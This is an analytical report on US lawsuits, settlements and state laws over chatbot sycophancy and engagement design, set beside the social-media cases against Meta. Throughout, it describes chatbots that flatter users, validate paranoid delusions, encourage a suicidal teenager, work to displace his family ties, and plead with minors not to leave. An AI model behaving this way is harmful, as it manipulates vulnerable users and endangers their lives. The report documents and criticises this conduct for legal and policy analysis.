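The judge also allowed the claims against Google. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and infrastructure that the app needed. If so, Google could be liable as a component maker, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). That liability could also give companies that supply models to chatbot makers an incentive to design them more safely.

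In July 2025, the judge denied a request to let the defendants appeal the ruling early. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, on terms they did not disclose. No appeal court reviewed the ruling and no jury heard the evidence. Other judges can follow the ruling but don't have to.

### Product or service

Strict product liability applies to products, not services. The plaintiff must show that a defect in the product caused the injury but, unlike in a negligence claim, doesn't have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

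Plaintiffs can win on the chatbot's design without proving that the company wanted people to talk for longer, because neither claim requires proof of that motive. Evidence of it could still raise the award, because California juries can add punitive damages when a company acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

The judge in *Garcia* treated Character.AI as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. One California judge held that Facebook was more like a service and dismissed a negligent design claim. A federal judge considered whether each disputed feature was a product.

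OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings. Negligence claims may survive even if a court accepts that description. Another California judge held that social media platforms were not products but still allowed a negligence claim against the companies. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore overstates the description's importance when it argues that accepting it would decide the litigation.

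### Design or expression

The *Garcia* ruling treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. Flattery is harder to classify. Users encounter it only as words, but those words result from the developer's choices about training data, reward signals and system prompts.

A plaintiff who objects to a single cruel or reckless sentence is mostly objecting to expression. The case about design is much stronger with evidence that a model endorses delusions across thousands of test conversations and that a differently trained model does not. *Garcia* therefore helps plaintiffs who challenge age checks more than it helps those who challenge sycophancy.

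### Section 230

Section 230 protects online services from liability for content supplied by others, such as a defamatory post by a social network's user. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its maker has a harder time claiming this protection.

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 make this argument, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. They point out that the statute does not protect a company that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI could reply that the information came from its users or its training texts. That reply is more convincing when ChatGPT quotes a web page than when it writes a message of encouragement to one person.

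Plaintiffs can also get around Section 230 by suing over a chatbot's features. A claim that a company should not have sent a notification, or should have ended a conversation, does not depend on who wrote the content. *Garcia* did not settle how the statute applies to chatbots.

### The First Amendment

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment bars claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). The company relied partly on its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote.

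The judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Winston & Strawn describe this as a rejection of the defence, but it was a narrow one, because the judge could have reconsidered this once there was evidence about how the chatbot produces its replies.

The same argument has since come up in litigation over the Florida shooting. In October 2026, a widow told the court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a court treated chatbot replies as protected speech, claims about flattery would be weakened most. Claims about notifications, age checks or missing tests would probably be easier to sustain.

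### Causation

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death, so plaintiffs in suicide cases must show that an exception applies.

OpenAI has relied heavily on disputing causation in the case brought by Adam Raine's parents. It said in November 2025 that Adam's full chat history showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

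A jury could reasonably give weight to both points. But the earlier suicidal thoughts do not show that he would have died that spring even if ChatGPT had encouraged him to talk to his family. The 100 referrals also help the plaintiffs, because they suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger and then continued the conversation, when OpenAI could have designed it to stop or bring in a person.

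### A reasonable alternative design

Many US courts require plaintiffs to show that the maker could have used a safer, practicable design. California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is what the Raines argue, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article published by the University of Minnesota's law school. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

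The first National Law Review article raises the objection that chatbots may not fit this analysis because nobody programs a particular reply. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words.

The objection is weak when applied to flattery. A developer can reduce a behaviour without explaining each instance of it, as OpenAI did when it added a penalty for sycophancy to GPT-5's training. Plaintiffs can propose that penalty, a test for sycophancy before release or a limit on conversations about suicide, and none of these requires tracing a chatbot's sentence to a line of code.

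Timing is a better defence. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, several months after Adam Raine died, so OpenAI can argue that the methods used in GPT-5 were not ready in time. Plaintiffs can answer that Anthropic had a sycophancy test in 2022 and that OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt within days of the April 2025 complaints. The plaintiffs would still have to show that such measures would have worked in a long conversation with someone in crisis.

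Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, so that companies are not discouraged from making repairs. Courts may admit the fix as evidence if the company denies that it was feasible. California has a similar rule for negligence but not for strict liability, so OpenAI's safety improvements could be used as evidence against it in strict liability claims there.

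### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The largest group of cases against OpenAI is Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court placed twelve lawsuits from across California before one judge (*Order Re*, 2026). Eight were in the original request and four came later.

Five of the original eight ChatGPT lawsuits concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of the eight also allege that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a law meant to protect people. The plaintiffs' lawyers write in Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* that the cases centre on GPT-4o.

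The plaintiffs' memorandum alleges that OpenAI fostered dependency through product features, including memory, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", constant availability and an "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". The experimental evidence on the effects of these features is uneven, and trials have not found that memory makes a chatbot more engaging.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines also allege that ChatGPT worked to displace Adam's ties to his family "in the pursuit of deeper engagement". As evidence, they quote a reply in which ChatGPT suggested that it knew him better than his brother did. Training on approval alone could have produced that reply, so the Raines would need OpenAI's internal records to prove that engagement was the motive.

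Discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, could be as valuable as a verdict. National Law Review expects plaintiffs to ask for safety evaluations, product plans and records of known risks. Settlements would probably keep much of this material private.

The cases have moved slowly. OpenAI supported coordinating them, while the Raines and the bank suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, opposed it. Coordination saves the parties from repeating the same work, but the February order also paused the cases until a new judge took over, which delayed disputes over documents and the legal basis of the claims.

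On 4 August, more than eleven months after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the cases were still pending on 1 December. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, so a verdict could influence only how it designs later models.

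Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the group expects them to join the coordinated proceeding. In November, another suit, over an alleged murder plot, accused OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The growing number of suits may do more to deter chatbot makers than the size of any one award.

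Courts can act faster when the request is narrow. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and to give his chat logs to the woman who feared him (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Her lawyer said the ruling took less than one business day. But OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the order did not change ChatGPT for anyone else.

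### The federal murder-suicide case

The estates of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, are suing over their deaths. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court on 11 December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother". That case is part of the San Francisco proceeding. Soelberg's estate filed a separate case in federal court later that month.

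The federal suit alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate users, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. It also says that Soelberg had divorced and struggled with alcohol. OpenAI could raise these as other explanations for his decline.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case because it overlapped with the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he considered the chatbot's role in Soelberg's suicide a different question from its role in his mother's death. He also reasoned that OpenAI might have known about one kind of risk and not the other.

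The ruling allows the two cases to run at the same time and does not address whether ChatGPT was defective. It could still affect incentives, because OpenAI must pay to defend itself in two courts, and a win in one might not end the case in the other.

OpenAI has an additional defence when a user attacks someone else. In the Florida State University litigation, it said that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for the company to argue that it could not have known when a user has discussed a delusion about a particular relative with the chatbot for months.

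### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The eight later suits share lawyers and long passages of text, but each state filed in its own courts, so judges in nine states may consider many of the same claims.

Bernard and Hendrix write that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states cite sycophancy and engagement as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users. Florida's complaint goes further into the motive by also alleging that OpenAI profited from longer use.

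States that sue under consumer protection laws avoid some of the obstacles that families face. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public usually does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death, and it can often seek a penalty for each violation. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service also matters less in these cases.

But a deception case may do less to change the design, because a company can correct a false claim about safety by withdrawing it or adding a warning, without changing the chatbot. To get the design changed, the states would need a court order or settlement that covers it.

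The complaints also cover grievances besides sycophancy, including the collection of children's data and incorrect tax advice. Iowa's complaint has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI could settle such a case with a payment and a promise about data, without making its models less flattering.

### What companies changed after the suits

Character Technologies and OpenAI both changed how they treat minors after families sued them, but both companies also faced many other pressures at the time.

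| Date | Lawsuits, laws and publicity | Company changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies | |
| December 2024 | More families sue Character Technologies | Character.AI announces a more restricted model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | The judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes plans for new safeguards |
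| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies about chatbots and children | |
| 16 September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify in the US Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction |
| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators propose a ban on AI companions for minors | |
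| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for minors |
| January 2026 | Garcia settles with Character Technologies and Google | OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction |

Character.AI made the more drastic change. From 25 November 2025, people under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still make stories and videos. The company gave up engagement it had previously sought, which is good evidence that outside pressure can outweigh the incentive to maximize engagement.

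The evidence that the *Garcia* lawsuit prompted Character.AI's announcement is much weaker. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued and five months after the ruling, but only 16 days after California's law and one day after the Senate bill. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits may have led to those reports and questions, in which case the effects of litigation and publicity are not entirely separate.

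Character.AI also had more reason to ban minors than to redesign its chatbots for everyone. It said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, while the lawsuits against it centred on children. A ban could remove much of its legal risk and keep most of its audience.

OpenAI responded sooner, describing its planned safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* on the day the Raines sued. The company is unlikely to have devised the whole plan that day, so the lawsuit and the news coverage probably affected when it announced the work more than its decision to begin it. They may also have sped up the launch, which came within five weeks.

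Parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory or voice. Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter rules if so. These measures could protect some teenagers, but three of the five people whose deaths are cited in the original San Francisco petition were adults.

The clearest reduction in flattery came with GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. The Raines filed the first suit of its kind against OpenAI 19 days later, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their lawsuit can't have caused the change, although *Garcia* was already under way and may have made OpenAI more cautious. The public reaction to the April update is a more obvious explanation.

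The October 2025 improvements in conversations about psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance followed the lawsuit, but they also followed the Senate hearing, the Federal Trade Commission's demand and months of reporting on delusions. Dated internal OpenAI messages could show when the work started and what reason managers gave. A comparison with companies that faced the same laws and publicity but no lawsuits would also help in judging the lawsuit's effect, particularly if those companies made similar changes at the same time.

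## What the social media cases made Meta change

OpenAI and Character Technologies changed their products voluntarily, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits mattered. Meta's latest changes to Instagram and Facebook are easier to trace to litigation, because a federal court ordered them in August 2026. The states suing Meta alleged that it had built infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, likes and appearance-altering filters to exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities and maximise engagement, according to Fortune (2026). The suits against OpenAI make a similar argument about closing questions, memory and flattery, but the social media cases are years further along.

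### From the first rulings to the verdicts

Other users make most of what people see on social media, so the companies invoked Section 230. Plaintiffs avoided it by suing over the features that deliver the content. In September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court accepted this distinction between features and content when Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok tried to keep the plaintiffs' experts from testifying. Citing earlier rulings, she held that the statute applies only if plaintiffs seek "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist" (Mekelburg, 2025, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*).

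Kuhl allowed 10 of the 11 experts to testify but barred them all from discussing the companies' intent. A psychiatrist could tell a jury what endless scrolling does to a teenager but not why a company built it, so plaintiffs needed the companies' own records to prove motive. The states' later case against Meta relied heavily on internal research and messages that Meta had to hand over in discovery, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

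In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for $6 million because their "addictive" design had contributed to a 20-year-old's harm, Stocktonia reports. New Mexico won a verdict against Meta at almost the same time, according to Gettysburg Connection's *Two verdicts in two days*. The state also argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Under that doctrine, which courts have applied to contaminated water and lead paint, a judge can order a company to remove a harmful condition as well as pay for it. In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $942 million in penalties and to limit minors to 90 hours of use a month.

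Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had meanwhile settled the first federal case brought by a school district. Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the companies, points out that the companies themselves had picked that case to go first.

The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August, three years after they sued. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, and the trial was due to last through October. Meta settled after eight days without admitting wrongdoing.

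### The terms

The attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the main settlement, 51 in all. Reports of 52 apparently include Texas, which settled separately for about $1 billion. New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida's attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts", according to Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*.

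The table shows the main rules for users under 18, drawn from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

| Feature | Rule | Who has to act to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined | A parent, to lift the limit |
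| Night use | No access from midnight to 6am | A parent, to lift the block |
| Notifications | Muted overnight and during school hours | On by default |
| Like counts | Hidden | On by default |
| Personalised feed | Teenagers may switch to a feed without recommendations | The teenager or a parent, to get the other feed |
| Autoplay | Teenagers may turn it off | The teenager or a parent, to turn it off |

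Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Meta must also show teenagers a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy.

The last column matters because few people change their settings. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, documents released in the litigation showed that fewer than 2% of users adopted some of Meta's safety tools, and that fewer than 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision. The time limit should therefore stay in place for most teenagers, since most parents won't get round to lifting it, but most teenagers will probably also keep the personalised feed.

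The two-hour limit is stricter than the one in the New Mexico order, which works out to about three hours a day. Other terms change less than they appear to. California lists a ban on cosmetic surgery filters among its achievements, but Meta says it already blocked those filters for teenagers and is only extending the block to extreme makeup filters.

### What it costs Meta

Meta guaranteed the states about $12 billion over ten years, and will pay about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar terms. In 2025, Meta had about $200 billion in revenue and $60 billion in profit, so the guaranteed payments average 0.6% of a year's revenue, or 2% of a year's profit. Even the full $17.1 billion would average less than 1% of revenue a year, which is why Fortune called the deal a 1% tax in a headline. Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equal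 to about two months' profit.

The $6 million Los Angeles award is trivial by comparison. Meta takes in that much about every 16 minutes, and YouTube owes part of the award. A verdict for one person matters to Meta mainly because it suggests how hundreds of similar cases might end.

Meta might have owed the states as much as $1.4 trillion if the trial had continued, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026). A court was very unlikely to award anything close to that, but even a 1% chance of it would be an expected cost of $14 billion, more than the guaranteed payments. Meta also faced pressure from possible legislation in California.

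The payments alone give Meta little reason to build safer products, because it owes the guaranteed amount whatever teenagers do from now on. The court order does give it a reason, because Meta risks further penalties if it breaks the rules. The rules' cost in lost advertising revenue depends on how many teenagers used the apps for more than two hours a day or late at night.

### What the settlement left alone

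Meta's apps still have infinite scroll, although the states named it in their case. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, as saying that Meta optimised its apps "for maximum engagement and profitability". Meta may still do this for adults, and for teenagers within their two-hour limit.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and independent researchers are unlikely to see the data. Scientific American describes a planned foundation for research on teenagers' well-being online.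 The foundation might publish some of the missing evidence.

Teenagers may also get around the rules. Meta will look for secondary accounts, but a specialist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) expects a determined teenager could still find a way. Better age checks would make this harder, but they would require information about every user, including adults. Lawfare warns that this threatens anonymous speech, which the First Amendment protects.

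The order took effect in late August and gave Meta six months to change its products, according to PPC Land (2026). The deadline is therefore February 2027, and it is too early to know whether the changes will reduce use, let alone improve anyone's health. So far, the case has established that legal pressure can force a company to accept limits on engagement.

### The clause on rivals

Meta argues that when one app restricts teenagers, "they simply move to another". The argument is self-serving, but the problem is real. Suppose two apps each earn $100 million a year from teenagers. If both limit use, each earns $90 million. If only one does, some of its users leave, so it earns $70 million and the other earns $115 million. Each app earns more without a limit, whatever the other does, so neither company will adopt a limit alone, even if both would give up $10 million to protect teenagers.

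To address this, the settlement makes part of the payment depend on Meta's competitors. Meta says it will release the last $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pay the states a matching amount, with half of the money depending on each company. Bansal and Hendrix include Snap among the rivals that must accept equivalent duties. If the rivals agree, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night block expands to 10pm–7am.

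The clause gives the states a large financial incentive to pursue Meta's competitors. It also protects Meta, which keeps the $5.3 billion if they refuse and can use the money to offset any loss of users. Keller has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors.

YouTube and TikTok would have to pay billions of dollars and would lose some usage if they settled, but they risk a trial if they refuse. AEI, a think tank, suggests the threat of being sued may persuade them to settle. But a company that thinks it has a stronger defence than Meta had, or expects a smaller penalty, could reasonably wait.

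TikTok settled with Alabama on 25 September, just before a trial, and agreed to a two-hour limit and a block from midnight to 6am for teenagers in that state (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). Keller considers TikTok's commitments weak compared with Meta's. She puts the initial payment at $116.2 million, and Alabama will get another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. A two-hour limit in one state does not meet Meta's condition, and neither YouTube nor Snap appears to have reached a comparable deal with the states.

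### Setbacks and objections

In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A school district is one step removed from the child who was harmed, so the ruling may not affect suits by young people or states, but it reduces the number of plaintiffs who can sue in California. In federal court, the companies settled the first school district's case in May, and the next case is due in January 2027.

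Keller objects to the settlements for a different reason. The First Amendment bars many of the laws states have proposed to protect children online, and she argues that officials are using private deals to obtain what they could not legally require. Users, including the teenagers whose access is restricted, have no meaningful chance to challenge the terms. If a challenge does succeed, settlements may be a less reliable way to change a design than the Meta case suggests.

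### From feeds to chatbots

Chatbots have features much like those in the states' complaint against Meta. Companion apps send notifications, and a question at the end of a reply keeps the conversation going much as autoplay starts another video. Claims about these features should carry over to chatbots fairly easily.

Chatbot flattery is different because the company's own model writes the words, which weakens the Section 230 defence but strengthens the First Amendment defence. A court can order Meta to mute notifications without considering their content, but an order to stop flattering people would concern the content of the replies.

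Chatbot plaintiffs often have better evidence than social media plaintiffs of what happened to one person, but much weaker evidence of what companies knew. A transcript can show a chatbot encouraging a delusion, while a record of the videos a teenager watched rarely shows how each video affected them. Meta had studied young users for years, and its research became evidence against it. OpenAI's internal documents on engagement and sycophancy remain mostly private, and the published experiments on chatbots have lasted only weeks.

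The chatbot cases also put less financial pressure on companies. Hundreds of individuals, school districts and states sued the social media companies, while far fewer plaintiffs have sued OpenAI. But nine of OpenAI's plaintiffs are states, and the threat of state penalties seems to have influenced Meta far more than one person's damages.

Some of Meta's remedies would suit chatbots better than others:

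| Term in Meta's settlement | Equivalent for a chatbot | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | A cap on daily conversation | Fewer very long conversations, in which safeguards can weaken, but no change to the replies |
| Night block | No access after midnight | Possibly more sleep, but no help for someone in distress at 3am |
| Muted notifications | No unprompted messages from characters | Less pressure to return, mainly on companion apps |
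| Optional non-personalised feed | An option to turn off memory | Probably little use, and a possible loss of warning signs from earlier conversations |
| Outside auditor | Access to training data, A/B tests and safety results | Could detect flattery if the order set a standard for it |

A time limit might also cost a chatbot maker less than it costs Meta. Meta loses ad sales when people scroll less, but OpenAI saves money when a subscriber sends fewer messages without cancelling. Accepting a limit on hours could therefore cost OpenAI less than making its model less agreeable, especially if the limit applied only to teenagers.

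A clause on rivals would be harder to write for chatbots. The concern about teenagers leaving Instagram is mostly about three competitors, but anyone can download an open chatbot model and run it without an account, a time limit or an age check. A settlement could bind the large companies, whose apps most people use, but some of those most attached to a chatbot might move to one that no settlement covers.

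## Statutes and regulators

Unlike a settlement, which binds only the companies that sign it, a statute covers every company that offers a chatbot in the state, and it can require changes before anyone is hurt. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

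### What each kind of rule changes

The laws combine several tools, and most of them leave a model's training alone.

| Tool | What the developer must do | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are talking to software | None |
| Crisis protocol | Detect talk of suicide and refer the user to help | May add a reward for safe replies, but doesn't address flattery |
| Ban on a feature or behaviour | Stop the chatbot from doing the listed things | Indirect, if retraining is the easiest way to comply |
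| Age limit | Identify minors, then protect or exclude them | None for the version that adults use |
| Audit | Let an outsider inspect its safeguards | Depends on whether the auditor examines training |
| Right to sue | Pay people harmed by a violation | Depends on the duty that the company broke |

Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI is the easiest rule to follow, but it is probably the weakest remedy for flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that an "AI" label did not make advice less influential.

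Bans on behaviour can do more. A developer could comply by filtering replies, rewriting the system prompt or retraining the model. A ban also applies whether the company wanted longer conversations or produced a flattering model by accident. But none of the state laws described below specifies which reward signals developers must use, or stops them from choosing the version of a chatbot that brings back the most users.

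### California, Washington and Oregon

California's SB 243 became law in October 2025. An earlier version would have required independent audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but neither provision survived. *SB 243* (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025) records that late amendments removed the audit requirement and significantly narrowed the bill's other requirements.

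Washington and Oregon followed in March 2026 with laws that do restrict engagement techniques. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*.

| | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Those able to sustain a relationship | Those designed to simulate one through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue |
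| When the rules for minors apply | The operator knows the user is a minor | The operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | The operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor |
| Reminders to minors that the chatbot is an AI | Every three hours, with a suggested break | Every hour | Every three hours, with a suggested break |
| Limits on engagement techniques for minors | None | Eight listed kinds | Variable rewards, guilt at parting and false claims about the chatbot |
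| Damages in private suits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | No fixed sum | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

All three laws exempt customer service bots, video game characters that discuss only the game, and most smart speakers. Washington also exempts narrow teaching tools, and Oregon exempts software that supports patient care. General assistants such as ChatGPT probably fall under the California and Washington laws, whose coverage depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker advertises it.

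Oregon's definition is easier to avoid. It requires all three relationship-building features, so a company could argue that the law no longer applies once its chatbot stops asking unprompted emotional questions. This change would remove one feature that may build attachment, but it would also free the company from Oregon's crisis rules.

The three-hour reminder will reach few users. In the month-long trial of ChatGPT, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. The reminder might reach someone who talks to a chatbot all night, but the California law doesn't require the chatbot to end the conversation.

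The crisis protocols cover adults as well as children. All three laws require operators to refer suicidal users to help, which OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly did for Adam Raine. Oregon also requires "additional intervention" for people who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. It leaves the details to clinical best practice, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) notes that the law does not define the term. An operator may be unsure whether it must repeat the hotline number, end the chat or involve a person.

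### A chatbot that pleads with a child

Washington's law comes closest to the behaviour that researchers found in companion apps. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. It lists eight:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
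- giving excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or total reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
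- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as the price of keeping the relationship

Suppose a 14-year-old tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely and begs her to stay. This matches the fourth item, but this part of the law applies only if the operator knows her age or directs the chatbot to minors. If she said she was 19 when she signed up, and the app is not aimed at minors, the operator may owe her only the duties it owes an adult.

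One bad reply does not automatically break the law, because the duty is to take reasonable measures. An operator has a good defence if it tests how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye and corrects replies that pressure them to stay, even if it misses one. Its defence is poor if it never ran those tests, or saw the results and did nothing.

The girl's parents may also struggle to sue. Washington enforces the law through its Consumer Protection Act, which lets private plaintiffs recover only for injury to their business or property. A subscription fee might qualify, but distress or lost sleep would not. The state attorney general can sue without showing such an injury.

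Washington's and Oregon's bans may not cover the curiosity hook, which kept people longest in the farewell experiments. The hook involves no simulated distress, so it would violate Washington's law only if it counts as discouraging a break and prolongs an emotional relationship. Oregon's ban on arousing guilt or sympathy probably doesn't cover it. Both states therefore most clearly ban the replies that companies already had a commercial reason to remove.

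Washington bans praise only if it is "designed to" foster attachment or prolong use, so a company could argue that its model learned to flatter by accident. The provision on simulated distress has no such condition.

### The stricter laws in California and New York

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill, AB 1064. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, Newsom said that California should protect children without a law that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether", and he promised to work on another bill the next year. The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

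New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on 28 October that prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The table compares the California statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), with the June text of New York's bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

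| Rule for under-18s | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Ban on flattery or sycophancy |
| Memory | Off by default, except for safety and some basic functions | No use of health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Notifications | Off by default | No specific rule |
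| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day by default | No limit |
| Independent audit | By 2029, then every two years | None |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per affected child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation |
| Suits by families | For actual harm | None; the attorney general enforces the law |

Only a parent can change the California defaults, and they stay in place if no parent's account is linked to the child's. They are therefore much more likely to affect use than an optional setting.

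Both states regulate flattery itself. California allows ordinary encouragement, such as praise for a good essay, because it is not out of proportion. New York's text doesn't define flattery, so a cautious company might train its chatbot never to praise children. The company could also end up with a chatbot that needlessly disputes what children say.

California's law lets a chatbot remember what it needs to keep a child safe, which would allow it to connect warning signs from separate conversations. New York's law has no such exception. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from using a child's mention of self-harm on Monday when the child returned on Wednesday, unless the attorney general's regulations allowed it.

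New York also comes closest to regulating engagement optimisation. One of its twelve banned features is output that optimises engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The rule applies to what the chatbot writes, so a company can still choose between two equally safe models based on how often users return.

California's law may affect release decisions more. Operators that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take steps to reduce them. A change like the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably qualify as a substantial modification. After the first audit, an operator must get another before releasing an update if its risk assessment shows increased danger to children. A worse self-harm score like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol could trigger an audit.

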